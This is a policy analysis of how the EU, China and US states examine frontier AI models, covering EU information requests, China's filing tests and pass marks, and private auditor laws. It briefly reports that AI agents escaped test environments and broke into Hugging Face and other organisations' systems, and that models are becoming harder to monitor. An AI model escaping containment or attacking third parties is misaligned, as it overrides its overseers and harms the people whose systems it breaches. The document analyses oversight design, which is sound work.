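Under the regulation, when the Commission judges whether an expert is independent enough to test a model, it considers any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the preceding 12 months. Many organisations with experience testing frontier models gained it by working for the developers, so this rule may leave the Commission with few experts to choose from.

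With this access the AI Office could reproduce a developer's results, including on versions of the model without the public product's filters. The scientists at New York's Binghamton centre can't do that with only what companies disclose. The AI Office can also act on an unfavourable result, because Article 55 requires developers to mitigate the risks as well as describe them. The Office can require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model or order its recall.

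The July amendments did not change these articles but widened the office's authority over products. With some exceptions, the office now has exclusive authority to supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. Its powers over these systems include on-site inspections, which do not appear in Article 91 or Article 92.

### The first requests

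The AI Office could use these powers from 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information under Article 91 within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. That is probably when the requests became public, since Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about them that weekend.

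More than 30 companies received requests, according to *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, an AFP report on Boursorama. One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and training data. Mondaq applies the figure of 30 only to the copyright questions and reports that the companies that received them hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. If that is right, most of the first wave was a completeness check. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler.

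The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the better reading is that companies had to answer them. Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company can ignore a "simple" request, as Mondaq explains, and the Commission must adopt a decision to compel an answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. It states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so.

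The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The same company would owe New York $365,000 for staying off the state's register for a year.

In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked the largest companies what safeguards they had, how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market. She called outside testing an obligation under the Act. Her view goes further than Steptoe's reading that internal testing can be enough, and is closer to the Code, which normally expects signatories to bring in outside evaluators.

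In mid-July, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of three organisations. On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safeguards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

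Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, or disclose it in response to a request for information.

The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced an evaluation of either company's models under Article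 92.

### Models still in the laboratory

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's attacks, which happened during tests. Companies can point to Article 2(8), which explicitly excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market.

The Commission's best answer is Article 55, which requires developers to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. If the exclusion covered everything before release, the reference to development would have almost no effect. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

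The Commission's position is stronger where an agent ran on a model already on sale, or on a later version of one. The Commission counts a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, so testing an updated version would count as testing a model already on the market. The position is weaker for a new model that the developer has never released, which may be the most dangerous model it has. A ruling for the companies on this point would leave the AI Office with no power over such a model until it went on sale.

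### The database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also has a register that works much more like New York's. It covers AI systems, meaning finished products with a purpose, regardless of the number of operations used in training. The "high-risk" class includes software that ranks job applicants, scores people for credit or marks exams.

Article 49 of the *EU AI Act* requires the provider of most such systems to register itself and the system in an EU database before the system goes on sale. Article 71 requires the Commission to set up the database with the member states, and most of it will be public. Nobody checks the entry on its merits before the system goes on sale. Another rule requires a private "notified body", or in certain cases the Commission, to assess some systems first, but that assessment isn't part of registration.

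The database also covers products whose providers say they don't belong in the high-risk class. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its recruitment software, for example, performs such a narrow task that it poses no significant risk. Once the provider has written down its reasoning and registered the system under Article 49(2), it can sell the software without meeting the high-risk requirements. By contrast, a developer that thinks its frontier model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class has to persuade the Commission. *EU Database Registration Requirements* notes that a national authority can reclassify the recruitment software later. The public entry is one of the few ways the authority would learn that the software exists.

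The Commission proposed to abolish that entry in the 2026 amendments. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* records that 60 civil society organisations, public authorities and individuals objected that a company could then avoid the register simply by claiming that its system wasn't high-risk. The legislature kept the duty but shortened the information required. It also delayed the main high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The registration duty in Article 49 is in a different part of the Act and kept its original date, but the classification rules were delayed, so in practice there will be little to register until those rules apply.

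The EU's instruments therefore cover the whole range from existence to reproduction:

| Instrument | When it applies | Deepest review possible |
|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | Within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of knowing that the model will | Completeness |
| Rebuttal (Article 52) | With the notification | Adequacy of the evidence about capability, not of the safeguards |
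| Published list (Article 52) | After classification | None; it records a classification |
| Framework and model report (Code of Practice) | Around the time of release | Adequacy, if the AI Office chooses to assess them |
| Information request (Article 91) | At any time, though companies may dispute it before release | Adherence, and adequacy on paper |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | At any time, with the same dispute | Reproduction |
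| High-risk database (Articles 49 and 71) | Before the product goes on sale | Completeness |

Only the first two rows and the last involve a step that the law requires of every developer or provider concerned, or that a developer can initiate. The AI Office decides whether to take any further steps.

### Examining after release

The first argument for this arrangement is that experts are scarce. An office that had to approve every version of every frontier model would spend much of its time on minor updates while developers waited. An office that chooses its cases can assign its best people to the model that worries them most. Release also produces evidence that laboratory tests can't, such as incidents, customer complaints and reports from employees. The AI Office has set up complaint and whistleblower tools to collect this evidence. And because the office doesn't approve models, a company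 can't cite its approval as a defense in a lawsuit.

An obvious objection to examining models after release is that the harm may come first. More than four months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' replies to the November questions. The AI Office had no enforcement powers until 2 August, but even from then it took 16 weeks to get written answers, and it had not yet announced a test of either company's models. A model can do a great deal of damage in that time. If the developer has published the weights, a later order to withdraw the model can't retrieve the copies. The Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk, so developers of open models with systemic risk have the same duties as developers of closed ones, but they too can release a model before the AI Office examines it.

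Virkkunen has nearly made this objection herself. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they hadn't tested enough, and said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. The Act doesn't require such a company to prove anything to the Commission before releasing the system. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

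The summer's incidents support licensing at the point of release less than they may appear to, because the models caused the damage while their developers were still testing them. A regulator that examined models only shortly before release would also have been too late to prevent it.

The EU's system does give the AI Office early warning, because the notification can arrive months before the model exists. The office could spend those months agreeing on access, choosing experts and preparing tests, and then evaluate the model in the last weeks before release, if the courts accept that Article 92 applies by then. In May 2026 the Commission could only ask for access. It had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without obtaining it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already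 tested the model. Since then the Commission has gained the power to require access, and it is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers say, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In urgent cases it can also order a developer to keep a model off the market while it investigates.

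## Tests before launch: China's filing system

In China, officials test a public AI service before it launches, and in practice the company waits until they accept its filing. The procedure is called *bei'an*, usually translated as "filing" or "registration", which suggests that officials only receive and store documents. An older procedure with almost the same name does work roughly like that, and confusion between the two explains some of the disagreement about how strictly China regulates AI.

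### Algorithm filing and generative AI filing

The older procedure, algorithm filing, dates from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) says these rules cover software that ranks, filters or personalises what people see online, such as short-video feeds, search results and shopping recommendations. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" extended the procedure to more software that generates text, voices, images and virtual people. A company has to file only if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning roughly that it could shape what the public thinks or help people organise. Under Article 24 of the 2022 rules, the company must report its name, the type of algorithm and its own assessment of it within ten working days of launching the service.

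The newer procedure is the filing of generative AI services under interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires services with the same public-opinion attributes to carry out a security assessment and then file under the 2022 rules. It doesn't mention official tests or require the company to wait for a decision. The tests developed in practice, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. In 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The lawyers described algorithm filing as largely a formality and generative AI filing as much harder, with several rounds of official testing. One lawyer said that "practice started first" and that formal law-making might follow.

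A public chatbot often needs both filings, but the two lists differ greatly in size. The algorithm registry held 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies by April 2025, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*. The list of filed generative AI services had 748 entries at the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The larger figure is not the number of models that Chinese officials have tested.

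### Full filing or registration

A company needs the full filing if it offers the mainland public a generative AI service that runs on its own model, or on another developer's open model that the company operates itself. The requirement doesn't depend on training computation or revenue, so a start-up with a small model follows the same procedure as Alibaba. A model used only by the company's own staff is generally exempt, according to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that sells help with filings.

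A lighter procedure, registration, covers applications that directly use a model that has already completed the full filing. For example, a travel company can register an app that sends customers' questions to DeepSeek's filed model with the company's own instructions about hotels and trains. If the company instead downloads an open model, trains it further on its own bookings and runs it on its own servers, it will probably need the full filing. Sabio treats any change to the model's weights as a reason to expect a full filing and mentions no minimum like the EU's one-third rule. An app that calls a foreign model with no Chinese filing generally can't use registration.

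Local cyberspace offices handle registrations. Full filings go first to the provincial office and then to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the city's guide for local companies, sets out the steps. The company obtains a form from the provincial office, runs its own security assessment, and submits the results with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If it isn't satisfied, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. Once the provincial office approves, the CAC reviews the documents and carries out its own technical review, then either issues a filing number or requires the company to restart the filing. A company that only registers an app doesn't have to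 submit the security assessment report.

The guide also calls for two kinds of test account, one with the company's moderation filters on and one with them off. This lets officials tell whether an acceptable answer comes from the model or from a filter that replaced a bad one.

### The security standard

The company's own assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the drafters based the standard on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which isn't legally binding in itself, but a company that ignored it would have trouble getting through the filing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security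 helped draft the standard.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", from inciting subversion and separatism to promoting terrorism, violence or pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, reputation or privacy
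- two failures of accuracy and reliability, which matter for services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance

A company first has to build its testing materials. It needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week, with at least 200 for each of the eight political and social risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides how to distribute the rest. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a bank of at least 500 that it should answer. The company updates all three banks every month.

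It then checks the training data and the model's answers against these pass marks:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, no size given | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
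| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

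The test in the last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model therefore has to give acceptable answers about Chinese politics, which is harder than refusing to answer.

### What a 90% pass mark allows

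When people check 1,000 answers, 100 can contain one of the 31 risks and the service still passes. The score is also only an estimate, because a different sample of questions would give a slightly different result. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about two percentage points. A service that scores exactly 90% probably has a true rate between 88% and 92%, where the true rate is the share of acceptable answers it would give to all questions of the kind in the bank. Real users ask other questions, and some of them will be trying to get a bad answer.

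A company that runs its own test can take advantage of this margin. If the true rate were 89%, just below the standard, a random sample of 1,000 from a large bank would still pass about one time in six. If the company drew five separate samples and reported only the best, it could report a pass about 60% of the time. It would also need to pass the software check, but it could repeat that too.

The more serious weakness is that the pass mark is an average over all 31 risks, with no separate mark for any of them. A bank of 2,000 questions can contain as few as 50 about promoting terrorism. A model that answered all 50 unacceptably and everything else well would still score 97.5%. The refusal bank can contain as few as 20 terrorism questions out of 500, so the same model could answer all 20 and still refuse 96% of the bank. An average suits a regulator that wants to control the general tone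 of a service, but it can easily miss a rare failure that could kill people.

The tests are also fairly easy. Bit Wise noted in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the 2024 draft relied on plain questions and answers and didn't require testers to try to trick the model. The scored tests in the final version have the same form, although the standard separately tells companies to monitor user input for malicious attacks.

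### Who repeats the tests

Developers run the standard's tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially nobody had done so. If the regime stopped there, it would resemble New York's but with more numerical requirements.

Officials then test the model through the accounts the company provides. The CAC doesn't publish its tests, and some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced them to agencies the lawyers couldn't name. The Decoder, citing a 2024 Financial Times report, described officials asking models a series of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. Officials have the company's question bank, so they could repeat the company's test exactly, but there is no public evidence of how often they do. Asking their own questions would be a better check, because a company can train a model to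 do well on questions it wrote.

The official tests may also be stricter than the standard. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, has said provincial offices often expect higher scores. It recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of the standard's 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase earns money from companies that worry about failing, but its advice is consistent with the lawyers' accounts of repeated rounds of correction.

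Officials have a harder time checking the training data. They can look at a company's records of its data sources and filtering, but the company could leave a questionable source out, as an anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued. In its introduction to the translation, CSET also doubts whether China can enforce the stricter requirements, because its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

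On the scale of depth used for New York and the EU, China's filing review reaches adequacy, because the standard sets minimum scores that a company can fail to meet. For the model's answers, it probably also reaches reproduction, at least in the sense that officials run their own tests. For training data, the review mostly checks only whether the company's records show that it followed the rules.

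### Numbers, delays and refusals

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reports in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing and 955 applications had completed registration by 31 October 2026. These totals don't equal the number of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes. A filing can be closely tied to a product. The CAC announced the filing of Apple Intelligence as an on-device service in July 2026, and Apple completed a further filing in November to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline on Yicai's news page *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

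Registration, the lighter route, is growing faster than full filing. In 2025, 330 applications registered and 446 services completed the full filing, so registrations made up about 43% of new entries. In September and October 2026, there were 224 registrations and 133 full filings, which raised the share to 63%. The CAC still accepted more than two full filings a day over those two months. Provincial offices do much of the work before a file reaches the CAC, but at that rate few services can receive the months of expert attention that the FDA gives a new medicine.

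No national rule guarantees an applicant an answer by a certain date. Sabio estimates that a full filing takes several months, especially if the model needs repeated testing, and an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's tests took months. A common cause of delay is a mismatch between the product and its paperwork, such as a filter that is described in the security assessment but doesn't work in the test account.

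Nobody outside the government knows how many services have failed, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. The Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The other 55% weren't necessarily refused. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public, and other developers may not have applied yet. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, since a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may keep trying for a long time, and others may give up without any public record.

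The state acts against companies that skip the procedure. A national campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled models, and local authorities that year mainly penalized companies over content and missing filings or registrations, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Filed services must display their filing number, so users and app stores can notice when one is missing. The CAC can also cancel a filing after launch.

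### Catastrophic risks in the standards

The filing standard has moved away from catastrophic risk since 2024. TC260-003 told developers to pay attention to long-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malicious software, or help to make biological or chemical weapons, but it gave no tests for these. The May 2024 draft of the national standard removed the passage, and the list of 31 risks in the final version doesn't restore it. Help with a biological weapon would presumably count as endangering national security or someone's health, but the standard doesn't require any test questions about it. A model that is very good at breaking into computer systems could still pass every test in the table.

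A few requirements in the final version would help against more serious dangers. Companies must regularly inspect their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and separate the computers that train a model from those that serve the public. Officials would find evidence of these measures in the company's records, but the standard sets no pass mark for them.

Other measures outside the filing system also address AI risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the same standards committee published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance and imposes no mandatory test. In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments published draft rules on research ethics that would require a second review by experts for certain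 projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems. This could be important because the review would take place during research, which the filing doesn't cover. In October 2025, China added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law that mentions risk monitoring and assessment in general terms.

A September 2025 guide to emergencies in generative AI services shows that China's priorities have not changed. Some incidents can require an immediate report to the authorities, and Mondaq gives serious violations of core socialist values and large data leaks as examples.

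In 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited companies to submit their models for a round of safety evaluations. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists tests of AI agents for security work and a measure of how autonomously AI can write code. These tests come closer to measuring the abilities that worry the AI Office in Brussels. But participation is voluntary, and a poor result doesn't keep a service off the market.

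Even if the filing standard had good tests for hacking and weapons, it would apply only when a company wanted to serve the public in mainland China. A company can train a model and use it internally without filing, so the filing couldn't have prevented an accident during testing, like the attack on Hugging Face. Bit Wise also suggests that some companies may launch abroad while they wait for a result at home.

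### A licence or a filing with conditions

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy, both quoted by Bit Wise, disagree about whether the filing system amounts to licensing. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned a simple registration into something more like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Angela Huyue Zhang says lawyers have observed that many companies now only register their security assessments with local offices and don't need a licence before launch.

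The legal text supports Zhang's view. Article 17 refers to filing, cites a procedure that companies complete after launch, and gives no grounds for refusal. A company that gets a bad result can also correct the model and try again, and most of the scores it needs are public. On this reading, China has a filing system with strict conditions that a competent company will eventually meet.

Sheehan's reading fits the full filing better. The company must wait while officials judge the product, and they can keep it off the market for as long as they are dissatisfied, which makes the filing a licence, whatever the article calls it. The chance to try again doesn't change this, since applicants for ordinary licences can usually reapply too. Zhang's description fits algorithm filing well, and it partly fits the registration of applications built on a filed model, where the company submits no security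 assessment report. Registrations now outnumber full filings among new entries, so her account may describe a growing part of the system. The CAC has reasons to continue in that direction. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and considering whether to reserve the thorough procedure for high-risk models. That August, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process" and reduce companies' costs.

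The system's informality makes it flexible but leaves applicants in a weak position. Chinese law lets a company seek administrative reconsideration of an official decision or challenge it in court. But if the provincial office keeps requesting corrections, the company may have no decision to challenge.

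## Examination by private auditors

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire private auditors, whereas in China, officials or agencies working for them test AI services. California is setting up public lists of auditors, and a bill in Congress would license some auditors.

Governments delegate examinations to private auditors partly because few people can examine a frontier model, and AI companies pay most of them more than a state office could. A private auditor can offer market salaries and pass the cost on to the developer. It can also start sooner than an agency that first has to obtain a budget. A developer may also show a contractor bound by a confidentiality agreement material it would hesitate to send to a public office. But delegation doesn't increase the number of experts, and a government that employs none can't easily tell a good audit from a bad one.

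### Three tasks

An auditor may check that a developer follows its own framework, judge whether the framework is adequate, or test the model. Each task needs different people. If a developer has promised to block 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, an accountant with some technical help could largely check whether it kept the promise. Judging whether 95% is enough requires someone who understands both biological weapons and filters, and testing the model requires access to it and staff who are good at getting past filters.

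People call all three tasks "auditing", so a law that requires an audit may require much less than its supporters suggest.

### Illinois: a yearly audit of compliance

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law is the first in the US to require yearly independent compliance audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

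The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor the first task, checking adherence. Section 10 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, and the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with that section. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. It can recommend improvements only to the developer's compliance processes. The audit provisions don't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough or to test a model.

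The audit may also be narrower than some summaries of the law suggest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering compliance with "the Act's obligations". But the audit clause refers only to "this Section", and the duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in a different section, Section 15. An auditor could therefore give a developer a clean report without checking whether it had concealed an incident. A later section, on accepting federal rules in place of the state's, implies that equivalent audits would cover incident reporting, so the legislature may have intended a wider scope than it wrote.

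The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The clause doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the model. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid it from taking notes or keeping copies. These restrictions would protect secrets, but they would make it hard for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

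The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it and sends the same copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can ask for access to the full report, but the developer may again redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

An adverse report carries no penalty of its own, but it would be evidence that the developer failed to comply with its own framework, which can bring penalties as high as New York's. A developer that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties. The Attorney General could probably also argue that an audit by a firm that is unqualified or has a conflict of interest doesn't count as the audit the Act requires. The Act provides no penalties for careless auditors.

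### California: two lists of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

California's AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The chaptered text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A developer that chose to have an auditor check its compliance with SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, would therefore have to use a registered auditor.

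Registration is mostly a formality. The auditor files its contact details, accreditations and operating procedure, and the agency must publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement. But the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, a power New York's office doesn't have over the developers on its register. Auditors must not review their own work, and they must list in each report any gaps in the evidence or access they had. They must also keep the documents behind their findings for ten years. A firm that audited a developer for both California and Illinois could have trouble doing so if the developer had used its right under Illinois law to forbid copying.

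SB 813 creates a more selective list of "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an auditor that the agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. This suggests that IVOs would judge adequacy and test models, but the law doesn't assign them any particular examination. It gives them no right of access and states that developers don't have to engage one to develop or deploy a model. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

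A developer might hire an IVO because an audit could help it in a lawsuit. If somebody claims that a model harmed them, an audit that followed a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The bill originally offered developers much more protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records in its successive digests that the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify models, and that courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, those bodies would have audited their own independence from the industry. A lenient certifier could therefore have sold developers substantial legal protection.

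A 2026 draft would have created a state commission to write "minimum compliance standards" and "advanced safety standards", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature dropped the commission and both sets of standards. The enacted law gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for choosing IVOs.

### Notified bodies in the EU

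The EU has long used private examiners for products such as medical devices and lifts. It calls them notified bodies because national authorities approve them and notify the Commission. Under the AI Act, they will examine certain high-risk systems, mainly AI in products that already need outside assessment and some systems for biometric identification. They will not examine general-purpose models.

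Notified bodies have more power than auditors under the American state laws. Under Annex VII of the Act, which applies mainly to biometric systems, a notified body judges whether the provider's quality management and technical documentation meet the Act's requirements. It can see the training and test data, run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's, and as a last resort obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. Where the Act requires a notified body's certificate before sale, the certificate works as a licence. A provider can appeal against a refusal, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements.

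### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would introduce two private examinations at the federal level. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill on 23 July 2026 (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and it went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The simpler examination in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, closely follows Illinois's. It would cover frontier developers that, over the preceding 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. An auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework. The bill would give the auditor access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents, which closes a gap in the Illinois text.

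The other examination would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to retain an IVO, which in this bill means an organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation were adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. It would report at least every six months, and the developer couldn't see the report before the government did. An organisation applying for a licence would have to describe the benchmarks and methods it planned to use, so its examinations could include testing.

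The bill's standard of adequacy is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. That could be surprisingly lenient. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion a year in benefits and carries a 2% yearly chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is

0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 deaths a year

If the IVO valued each life at $10 million, a round figure of the kind US agencies use, the loss would be $20 billion and the model would pass. It would pass even if a cheap safeguard could cut the risk by nine-tenths, because the definition doesn't cover what else the developer could have done. The IVO wouldn't have to use this calculation, and the Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments. But the definition leaves a private firm to decide how much risk the public should bear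 in return for a company's product.

An IVO's adverse report wouldn't itself stop a release, but according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the Commerce Secretary would have a separate power to suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

The duty to retain an IVO could also start late, because it begins no sooner than a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. If every qualified applicant had financial ties to AI companies, the Under Secretary couldn't make the required finding of independence, and nobody would examine adequacy under the bill.

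The regimes also differ in how much control the government has over the examiner:

| Regime | Who approves the examiner | Who pays | Who receives the findings | How the examiner can lose its status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nobody | Developer | Developer; the state and public get redacted copies | No procedure |
| California, AB 1405 | State agency, by registration | Usually the audited company | Audited company | Removal, after written notice and a chance to cure or contest; the accountancy board investigates accountants |
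| California, SB 813 | State agency, by designation | The assessed company may pay, at market rates | No duty to send findings to the state | Suspension or termination, under procedures the agency must write |
| EU, notified bodies | National authority | Provider | Provider; the authority learns which certificates the body issues, refuses or withdraws | The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation; the Commission can step in |
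| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Nobody | Developer | Developer; federal officials and the public get redacted copies | No procedure in the audit clause |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Under Secretary of Commerce, by licence | Developer retains the IVO | Under Secretary and developer at the same time | Revocation on grounds set by regulation |

### The conflict of interest

The usual argument against private auditors is that developers choose and pay them. An auditor wants repeat business, and a developer would rather rehire an auditor that found nothing wrong. If leniency is hard to detect and has few consequences for the auditor when detected, lenient auditors will win business from strict ones, even if nobody takes a bribe. There is a reply to each step of this argument, and the laws adopt some of these replies.

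The standard response to the objection that developers pay their own auditors is to separate the fee from the result. Illinois, SB 813 and, for its compliance audit, the FRONTIER Act all forbid a developer from making payment depend on the findings. This prevents the crudest abuse, but a developer can still pay a strict auditor in full and hire a different one the next year.

Rotation deals with that problem more directly. An auditor that has to leave after a fixed number of years has less to gain from pleasing the client. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's financial audit to change every five years, and EU law generally requires such companies to change audit firms after ten. Neither Illinois nor California requires AI auditors to rotate. Because so few firms are qualified, frequent rotation might replace an auditor that understood a developer's systems with one that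 didn't.

Employees of auditors can also have an interest in pleasing the client. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company within 12 months of finishing the audit. The enacted version bars individuals from seeking or negotiating a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their part ends.

Government re-testing addresses the difficulty of detecting leniency. An auditor that cares only about money will be honest if

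p × L > G

where p is the chance that the government catches a lenient report, L is what the auditor then loses, and G is what it gains by keeping the client happy. Suppose a client is worth $20 million in future profit, and losing its licence would cost the auditor $100 million. The chance of detection has to exceed 20%. If officials re-examine one audit in ten and spot leniency half the time, the chance is only 5%, and L would have to exceed $400 million. Without a re-testing programme, even severe sanctions may not deter much.

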